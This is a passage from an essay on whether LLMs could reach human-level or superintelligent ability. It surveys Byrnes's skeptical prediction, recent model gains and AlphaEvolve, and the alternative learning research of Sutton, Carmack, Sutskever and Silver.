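Many researchers expect LLMs to reach human level before any rival approach is ready. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that LLMs would never become superintelligent, whatever further training or tools developers gave them, and that people would find this out "quite soon". He thought most of their ability came from imitating human text, which would make it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know.

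By late 2026, frontier models had weakened part of that argument. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the recent gains from practice at *Earthborne Rangers* show that models can work out things they did not already know. But both tests use games with clear rules and goals, and playing them is very different from founding a billion-dollar company without help. The question is still open, and Byrnes's prediction looks more likely to be wrong than when he made it.

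LLMs might also find the new algorithm themselves. So far, the AI programs whose discoveries can be measured have mostly refined known methods. The better coding agent in the nanoGPT contest beat the best human entry by only 2%. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses LLMs to write and improve programs, sped up one part of Gemini by 23%, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

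Byrnes expects LLMs to remain helpful tools in this research, as programming libraries are. He adds that his argument would change little if they did more. He is right as far as the home computer is concerned, because an algorithm needs the same hardware whether people or LLMs discover it. If human-level LLMs came first, they could shorten the search for a compact successor.

### Who is looking?

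According to Dubach, Sam Altman has bet that researchers will find another architecture that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on LSTMs. Several well-known researchers are looking for a larger change in how AI learns, but their published results are much more modest than their aims.

In 2025, Richard Sutton presented a plan called OaK (Options and Knowledge). An OaK agent would invent its own subgoals, learn behaviours that reach them, learn to predict the results of those behaviours, and use the predictions to plan. It would do this for as long as it ran. Sutton said parts of the plan depend on methods that don't exist yet, including reliable ways for deep networks to keep learning.

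He and his colleagues studied that problem in "Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning" (2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each involving telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, because the networks gradually lost the ability to learn. Resetting a small number of little-used artificial neurons during training prevented this. The method fixes a weakness that people don't seem to share, but it has not produced a human-level learner.

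John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, works with Sutton and shares his interest in learning from a continuous stream of experience. Its robot plays a real Atari console, so it has to deal with delays and imperfect movements that most game-playing programs never face. The robot isn't yet evidence that the company has found any of the few insights Carmack thinks are missing.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In a November 2025 interview, he argued that today's models generalise far worse than people and guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He said he had ideas about what was missing but would not describe them. His company had not published a model or method by then, so outsiders could not judge whether the ideas worked or how much computation they would need.

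David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. The most relevant published result is from his time at DeepMind. "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" (2025) describes a program that searched for a learning rule by measuring how well many game-playing agents learned with each version. The rule it found beat those designed by people on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and also worked well on games not used in the search. A computer can therefore improve on human-designed learning rules, at least for games, but this search ran on hundreds of Google's AI chips.
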